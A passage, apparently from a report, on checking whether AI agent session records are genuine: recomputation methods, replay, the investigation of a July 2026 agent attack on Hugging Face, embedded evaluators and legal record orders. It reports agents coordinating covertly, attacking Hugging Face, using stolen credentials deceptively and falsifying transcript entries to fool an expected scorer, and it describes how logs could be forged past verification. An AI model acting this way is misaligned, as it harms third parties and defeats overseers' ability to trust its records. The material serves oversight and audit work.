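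Some attacks use only software. The blog Unmitigated Risk's list of past attacks includes one example, CacheWarp, which defeated the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP in 2023. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the monitor should check that the statement shows a current version of the processor's internal software.

### Running the model again

Recomputation doesn't depend on the processor's secrets. A verifier runs a recorded input and the reply that supposedly followed through its own trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the reply is consistent with what that model would produce. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the model can process a finished text all at once instead of producing it one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this typically gives three to five times the throughput.

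The verifier needs the following from the platform:

- the model's weights (the numbers that define it), in the version that was in use at the time;
- the complete input for each reply, including the system prompt, tool definitions and any hidden reasoning;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are;
- for some methods, the random seed or a set of fingerprints saved during the original run.

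Anthropic's current export would not be enough, because it leaves out the system prompt, the tool definitions and the raw reasoning. The first requirement is even harder to meet, because companies that sell access to closed models do not hand out the weights. The rerun would have to take place on the vendor's machines or with a third party that the vendor trusts with a copy. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a customer can check a hosting company without special access.

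#### Why identical runs differ

A verifier can't simply require identical text. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from the left gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. Adding the two fours first gives 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

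A processor running a language model performs billions of such additions. Their order depends on the type of processor, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that changes the rest of the reply. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large open model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with random sampling switched off. Special software can remove this variation on identical hardware, but a platform may use several kinds of processor.

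Both TOPLOC and DiFR therefore measure how much a recorded reply differs from the verifier's computation and compare that difference with the differences found in honest runs.

#### TOPLOC

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the platform saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens as the model writes. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full set of values would need. The verifier later recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint.

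A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For the number format most models use, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or have a median difference above 8. The exponent results show how much room there was on either side of the threshold:

| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
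|---|---|
| Same model on different processors or with different software | At most 28 |
| **Threshold** | **38** |
| Same model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after seeing the results for different hardware and number formats. The tests with altered prompts and different models are better evidence, because the thresholds were not based on them. The hardware tests used 1,200 replies for each combination of processors. Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, no false alarms in 1,200 replies would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, by the approximation used earlier for seeded sessions.

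Saving and checking the fingerprints takes little time. Saving them added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check computers belonging to volunteers and strangers. The project checked a random sample of their work, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Since the contributors did not know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to compute all of them honestly.

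TOPLOC has a serious gap when used on session records, because its fingerprints show that the model processed the text, not that it chose the words. A platform could write any text, run it through the correct model, save the resulting fingerprints and pass the check. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a cheap model writes the reply and the expensive model only supplies the fingerprints. TOPLOC also has difficulty with slight changes to a prompt or to the model's weights.

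#### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues check how each token was chosen. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampling software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly and calculate which token the software should have picked.

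Each token *i* has a total of *ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*, where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for the token, *gᵢ* is its noise and *T* is the temperature. The method, called Token-DiFR, measures the gap between the highest total and the recorded token's total. Suppose the verifier's totals are 4.40 for "file", 4.38 for "test" and 1.10 for "archive". If the recorded token is "file", the gap is zero. If it is "test", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it is "archive", the gap is 3.30, which is very unlikely to be due to rounding.

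In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier caps extreme gaps so that one outlier can't dominate, then averages the gaps over many tokens. It sets the threshold using averages from honest runs on every kind of hardware it accepts. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated the method with false alarms limited to 1%. At that rate, a monitor who checked 1,000 honest batches would still get about ten false alarms, so after a single alarm the monitor should check a larger sample before accusing anyone.

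The number of tokens needed depends on how much the platform changed. In tests on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters:

- Token-DiFR almost perfectly detected a model compressed to 4 bits per number, a common way to save money, within 300 tokens.
- Detecting a milder compression of the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.
- When the honest runs came from several kinds of processor, the method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in the largest model. On matching hardware, it could do so within a few thousand tokens.

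A variant, Activation-DiFR, uses internal fingerprints, as TOPLOC does. It detected the 4-bit model from two tokens and did not need the seed, but like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the software chose the words.

| Method | Saved or shared by the platform, besides weights and inputs | Reported errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Fingerprints | None in its own tests | 8 bytes per token |
| SVIP, an earlier method | Fingerprints, plus a detection model that someone has to train | 3% false alarms, 4.4% misses | 20 KB per token |
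| Token-DiFR | Seeds and sampling code | Near-perfect for 4-bit compression after 300 tokens, with false alarms limited to 1% | No extra work for the platform; one pass through the model for the verifier |
| Activation-DiFR | Fingerprints | The same after 2 tokens | About 0.3 to 7 bytes per token to detect the milder compression |

The figures for SVIP come from Ong and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method.

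Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the rerun and let the vendor keep its weights secret, but they are far too slow for routine use. Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM, one such system, would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives a figure of about 120 seconds per interaction for its own approach and recommends it only for high-stakes uses such as financial settlement.

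#### What a rerun could reveal about a session

The published tests were designed to catch a provider that serves a cheaper or faulty model. The same calculation should also reveal some of the edits a platform makes to its records, though the tests did not cover that case.

If the platform replaced the agent's final message in the folder session with invented text, the new words would rarely match those the model would generate with the session's seed. The closest published test used text generated with the wrong seed, which is plausible but reflects the wrong random choices. Token-DiFR detected such text within 100 to 500 tokens. A false sentence may contain only 20 tokens, so a monitor would have to check the gaps for each message instead of the average for a whole batch.

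Omitting event 7, in which the agent deletes the archive, could also be detectable. The model wrote event 8 after reading event 7, so a rerun from the shortened record starts from a different input. TOPLOC's tests with altered prompts suggest that even a small difference of this kind can be detected. Replacing the user's "no" with "yes" might be detectable in the same way, because the model read the original "no" before writing the agent's later replies.

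A careful platform could avoid both traces by making the false change first and then running the model again to produce every later reply. The new record would be consistent, and a verifier's recomputation would confirm it. Checkpoints held by outsiders help because the platform would have to make the change before committing to the original replies. The platform should also commit to the seeds in advance, or it could try many seeds until one produced the reply it wanted.

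The user's messages and the tool results are inputs, so recomputation takes them as given. If the platform invents a tool result and the model responds to it, the rerun will not expose the fabrication.

### Testing for a substituted model from outside

Some tests of whether a platform is running the advertised model need only ordinary access to its public interface. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. They also mention a fault at Anthropic that degraded its models' replies for weeks before anyone identified it, so a poor result does not prove intent.

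Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests. Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, sends the same prompts to the platform and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are, character by character or token by token. If replies from the same source are more alike than replies from different sources, the two models probably differ.

The second test, by Zhu and colleagues, collects one reply from the platform and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model for each prompt. It then ranks the platform's reply among the trusted copy's replies, using the trusted copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely over many prompts, so if the platform's replies cluster at one end, the platform is probably running a different model. The test could not reliably distinguish a model compressed to 8 bits from the original.

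Both tests compare overall patterns, which a platform can imitate. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a simpler statistic, the average probability that the trusted copy gives to the platform's tokens. They adjusted the temperature of a compressed model so that its average matched the original's. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

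A monitor can test an open model more precisely by setting the temperature to zero. Each output token should then be the one with the highest score, so the monitor doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check several companies that host a small Llama model. But a dishonest company could serve the correct model only when the temperature is zero, since few ordinary customers use that setting.

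The monitor has no trusted copy of a closed model. It can save a large set of the model's replies and compare them with replies to the same prompts a month later. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but not which version was the advertised one.

All of these tests check only what the interface serves during testing. They can't show which model wrote a reply in last month's session record. A platform that recognised the test prompts could also answer them with the correct model, as it could with seeded sessions.

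### Replaying a whole system

Recomputation checks the model but not the harness. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to check everything a computer did by rerunning its software. The software runs in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The virtual machine keeps a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the entire run, and it needs no special hardware.

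Suppose Alice relies on software that runs on Bob's computer. The check works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an exact copy of the software, including the operating system.
2. Bob runs it in the accountable virtual machine, which records every message in a hash-chained log. It also records anything else that could vary between runs, such as clock readings and the exact moment of each interruption.
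3. Every message from Bob's machine carries a signed hash of the log up to that point, and Alice keeps these. Alice signs her own messages, so Bob cannot invent one.
4. To carry out an audit, Alice obtains the log and compares it with the signed hashes she has kept.
5. She starts her own copy of the software, feeds it the recorded inputs at the recorded moments and compares its output with the log. Any difference shows that Bob's machine did not run the agreed software correctly.

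Alice does not have to trust the virtual machine on Bob's computer, because if Bob modifies it to produce a false output, no correct run of the agreed software will match that output, whatever he writes in the log. Alice can also give the log and the signed hashes to a third party, who can repeat the audit.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on cheating in the online game Counterstrike. They examined 26 real cheats and concluded that the method would detect all of them, although for 22 this depended on how the cheat was built. They ran four, and the audit caught each one without flagging honest players. The game ran 13% slower, and the compressed log grew by about 148 MB an hour. An audit took roughly as long as the game. Replaying a log of 2,216 seconds took 1,977 seconds. Auditors can save time by checking only parts of a log, but they may then miss a fault in the rest.

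A platform could run an agent's harness in such a machine. It would have to give the auditor the exact software, the log and copies of the machine's state. The falsified aider records would probably fail the audit, because the agreed version of aider would write a different chat history when given the same replies from the model.

An agent's session is much harder to replay than a game, mainly because much of what the agent does depends on other people's systems. A website that the agent read in March may have changed by October, or may no longer exist. Running the tool calls again could also do damage, such as sending a second email or making a second payment. The auditor therefore has to replay the recorded results instead of contacting the live services.

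False inputs are a problem again here because ordinary websites do not sign their pages. In the game, every player's machine signs its messages, so a cheat cannot invent what another player sent. A platform, however, could put an invented web page in the log, and the replay would still correctly show how the harness responds to that page. In 2010, Haeberlen and colleagues listed a related problem, communication with parties outside the system, as unsolved for using their method in cloud computing.

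The model is also hard to replay, because the prototype could replay only a single processor core, while a large language model runs on many processors whose results vary slightly from run to run. An auditor could treat the model as an outside service, feed its recorded replies back to the harness to check the harness, and check the replies themselves with Token-DiFR. For the remaining inputs, the auditor would need evidence from the systems that sent them, such as a signed receipt from the service or the mail server's log.

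## Inspecting records on the platform's premises or by legal order

An inspector working inside the platform can read material that current exports leave out, such as a model's raw reasoning, and can ask engineers how the logging system works. The platform normally chooses who comes in and what they may read and publish. A court or regulator can override some of those choices but usually starts from the same records.

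### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The fullest public example is the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR published their report on 26 August.

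The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators wanted to find out what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and how they had worked together.

OpenAI controlled much of the arrangement:

- It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own technical report traces the agents' improvised messages back to May, so the earliest activity fell outside.
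- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. These did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound.
- The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request datasets, and they could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important without explanation, and they reported that it had not.

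They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

### From 285 transcripts to about 1,300

OpenAI supplied roughly 285 transcripts in two batches, first about 80 and then about 200. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. It also supplied the contents of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

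A selection like this can mislead even if every transcript in it is genuine, because it may leave out agents that took part without leaving the expected signs. To check for this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board in early August and judged that 15 concerned the attack. They could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of the 15, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the selected transcripts held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

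The investigators asked for broader data on 3 August but offered to continue without it if their report explained the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that collecting the data would take substantially longer. In the draft they submitted on 7 August, the investigators warned that the set probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity. Five days later, OpenAI invited them back to examine a larger set.

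The new set came from a much simpler search, which looked for every ExploitGym transcript between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board's location. The set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators did not learn until this last visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

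### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

The investigators repeated the tracing test on the larger set. They drew another 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI system search every transcript for the action that wrote each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
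| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(METR's more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it may count one message twice.)

Agents in the set had written 99 of the 100 messages, so METR concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But some of their transcripts ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's container was reset. METR therefore estimated that the transcripts held only a little over 90% of the activity. A separate calculation put the loss from resets at 3% to 4%.

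With one failure in a sample of 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages from missing agents is about 4.7%, so the sample only just supports a claim that other agents sent more than 95% of messages. With seven failures, the upper bound on the share of missing actions is about 13%.

The test also depended on OpenAI for both records. Comparing the transcripts with the board would probably reveal an accidental gap in the transcripts, because different systems stored the two records. But a company that wanted to hide an agent could remove it from both. The tracing test did not use Hugging Face's records, which could have provided an outside check on the attack itself. The investigators did find that the transcripts agreed with Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access to its systems.

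The test could not cover agents that posted nothing on this board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same software. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Some agents also communicated through outside services.

#### Missing timestamps

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could not establish which of two agents had acted first.

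They estimated the missing times from clock readings that happened to appear in an agent's session, for example in a reply from a web server. If entry 200 showed 10:00 and entry 300 showed 10:10, entry 250 would get an estimated time of 10:05. That estimate would be wrong if one slow command had taken up most of the ten minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, with 99.8% of the estimates within five minutes. These figures are probably too favourable for the transcripts as a whole, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which agreed with the investigators' estimates to within a few minutes.

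#### Falsified entries and OpenAI's attestation

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool results that agents had falsified. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher, because its search missed some cases that the investigators found by other means. All the falsifications they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set one up.

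OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copy to check against. They also relied on OpenAI's word that it had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and that the investigators were not missing any critical steps from the preceding days.

The investigators could not rule out several other possibilities:

- Agents might have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, since some had administrator access to the system behind it by the previous day.
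- Some transcripts might contain falsifications too subtle for the search to find.
- Agents might have edited stored transcripts afterwards, especially once they had broken into more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

METR considered it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. It also argued that successful large-scale falsification would probably have left less successful attempts behind, and it found none. This argument applies to the agents because they were experimenting and making mistakes, but it gives little reason to believe that a company hasn't edited its own records.

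OpenAI's technical report appeared at the same time, and the investigators' scope did not include checking it. The two accounts differ in at least one detail. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14. Both figures could be right if they count different things, but neither report resolves the difference.

### AI systems as readers of transcripts

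Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the three investigators to read in six days. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked selected passages by hand.

METR reports several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten passages, of which only three to six were real examples. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

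The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

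METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis. METR noticed no specific case but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Using another company's model for the analysis would reduce this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's model process its agents' raw reasoning.

Even an honest reader can produce mostly false alarms when falsification is rare. Dai and colleagues tested two models, one of which flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. If 13 of 1,300 transcripts contained a falsified entry, that model would flag about six of the falsified transcripts and 64 of the others, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct. The other model flagged 85% of altered records and 42% of unaltered ones, so it would find 11 of the 13 but also flag about 540 genuine transcripts.

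An investigator can estimate how many falsified entries an AI reader misses by planting some in copies of the transcripts. If the reader finds 40 of 50 planted entries, or 80%, and also finds 96 falsified entries that were not planted, the true number of those is probably closer to 120. This estimate works only if the planted entries are about as hard to find as the others. Reading a random sample by hand can reveal kinds of falsification that nobody thought to plant.

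### Disagreement over the terms

Mother Jones criticised how little time the investigators had and how heavily they relied on AI agents, and concluded that the work was "not exactly a complete study". The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR acknowledges this reliance in its report, but says that without AI, an investigation of this size would have been infeasible in the available time.

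The investigators, METR and Redwood, defended the arrangement. OpenAI invited them back twice, raised the limits on their use of its models and shared over a thousand transcripts that included raw reasoning. Their summary of the work called this "an excellent precedent". OpenAI's technical report says their assessment informed its own analysis.

METR also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They say they stand by their conclusions.

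The tracing test is evidence for both sides. It showed that the first set was badly incomplete, and OpenAI responded with much better data. But the investigators could not have forced OpenAI to provide it, and without the larger set they would have published a report based on less than a third of the activity.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company under agreed access rights, often for weeks or months, and not only after an incident. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 was an early version of closer access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

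METR and Redwood tested an arrangement with deeper access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary on 22 October. Each sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

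METR's review estimated that, for models that match or exceed GPT-5.5, 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The monitoring system did not cover the remaining 6% to 25%, so an outside monitor who receives only OpenAI's alerts cannot infer anything about that traffic from the absence of an alert. Eligibility also does not mean that a human or an AI examined a particular session.

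#### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Two of the agreements give the assessors access to material similar to session records. METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest training run of one type and includes records of what the model did during training and testing, as well as OpenAI's monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to undermine the controls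 on them, including during internal use.

Apollo's terms bar its staff from publishing what they learn in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let them say so and explain how this limits their conclusions. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

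Transluce has agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, in a pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics said that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list, which could discourage that employee from telling them about a missing or altered log. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could withhold information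 from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as useful voluntary work, but agreed that the assessors did not have employee-level access.

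#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-level access. In comments published by Global Security Mag on 16 October, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called this exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs supported the arrangement but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would have to keep up with as much material as employees while also designing their own tests. He compared the METR team unfavourably with the large, rotating teams of examiners at big banks.

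Broad access can matter more than the number of people checking session records. An evaluator who can choose a random run, find its records in several internal systems and ask the responsible engineer about a gap can learn more than one who receives a thousand selected transcripts. But the company owns all these systems, so the evaluator's findings are stronger evidence against tampering by an employee than against falsification directed by the company.

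### Who can compel a platform to produce records

Several laws compel a platform to keep or hand over records. These laws differ in who can use them and in what happens if the records are false.

| Legal route | Who can demand records | What tests whether they are true |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | National authorities | No automatic test; fines for false or misleading answers |
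| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission can evaluate the model itself; fines for false answers |
| California's frontier AI law | State authorities receive reports | No automatic test; penalties for some false statements |
| US subpoenas and discovery | Parties to a lawsuit, and some government agencies | Questioning under oath, experts, and comparison with other parties' records |
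| Court preservation order | A court, usually at a party's request | Nothing in the order itself |

#### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs that help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale and let the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Each must keep only the logs under its control, so the duty for an agent on a customer's machine may be split between the vendor and the customer.

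These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that writes software or organises files is usually not high-risk. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 12 would probably not have covered OpenAI's ExploitGym runs.

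Under Article 21, a national authority can demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. The logging articles don't give this right to customers, independent auditors or people harmed by the system. They also don't require hashes, outside checkpoints or a second record. A company can be fined for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if the authority finds out. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

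#### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models, which underlie most agents, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include session records from a serious incident, although the article does not mention them.

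Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

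Such an evaluation tests how a model behaves now. To check whether a session record from March was true, the Commission would still need the original inputs and evidence from outside the provider. But it could use its access to arrange the recomputation that an ordinary customer cannot do on a closed model.

#### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how much they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an independent audit. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.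 A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. A state can learn from these reports that an incident happened, but they are still the developer's own account.

Requiring an audit does not necessarily solve that problem. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from different groups, often using data from the employer or the tool's vendor. The calculation may be correct even if someone left applicants out of the data. An audit law for agents would need to give the auditor a way to check whether the records are complete, such as access to a gateway's log or the right to choose sessions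 at random.

#### Subpoenas and court discovery

In a US federal lawsuit, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party ask another to produce electronic records or allow it to inspect, copy, test or sample them. A party can use a subpoena under Rule 45 to seek records from companies outside the case. However, the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, can prevent some service providers from disclosing the content of users' messages in response to a civil subpoena, so a party may have to get that content from the user instead.

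A record that a company produces in litigation may still be false, but the opposing party has ways to challenge it. That party can question an engineer under oath and require the company to name a witness to testify on its behalf about the logging system. An expert can compare the produced records with hashes or earlier copies. A court can also allow direct inspection of the company's systems, but courts do not grant this routinely and usually expect a reason to doubt the produced records.

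Government agencies have similar powers before a lawsuit begins. A company that answers a civil investigative demand for documents from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, must certify under oath that it has produced everything the demand required. The certificate resembles OpenAI's attestation to METR, but the person who signs a false one can be prosecuted. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

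For a monitor, the main advantage of legal orders is that they can reach several record-keepers. A website owner who would refuse to give an outsider server logs may have to produce them under a subpoena. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state could seek OpenAI's session records for those incidents and compare them with logs from the affected organisations. The dates and questions that limited METR's investigation would not apply to the state, although a court could limit its requests in other ways.

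#### Orders to preserve records

A subpoena is of little use if the platform has already deleted the record. In the US, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a court can order it to keep records that it would otherwise delete routinely.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered consumer chats and ordinary use of OpenAI's API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements. It could not recover chats that OpenAI had already erased. OpenAI's duty under the order to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

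The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The company that holds the records usually has to extract the sample and remove personal details, so the other side needs to know how it did both. The same difficulty would arise with agent session records.

If a company loses electronic records it should have preserved, Rule 37(e) lets a federal court order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The court can instruct a jury to presume the lost records were unfavourable to the company only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. Intent can be hard to establish when the surviving log is consistent with both a crash and deliberate deletion.

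A customer who expects a dispute should therefore write to the platform immediately, identify the sessions and ask it to suspend deletion. Under OpenAI's 30-day limit for Codex logs, for example, waiting six weeks could be too late. The letter should ask for the stored entries, the exported transcript and any earlier versions, hashes, crash reports and records of who accessed the log. The customer should also write to other organisations the agent contacted, because a request to the platform does not stop a mail provider or website from deleting its own copy.
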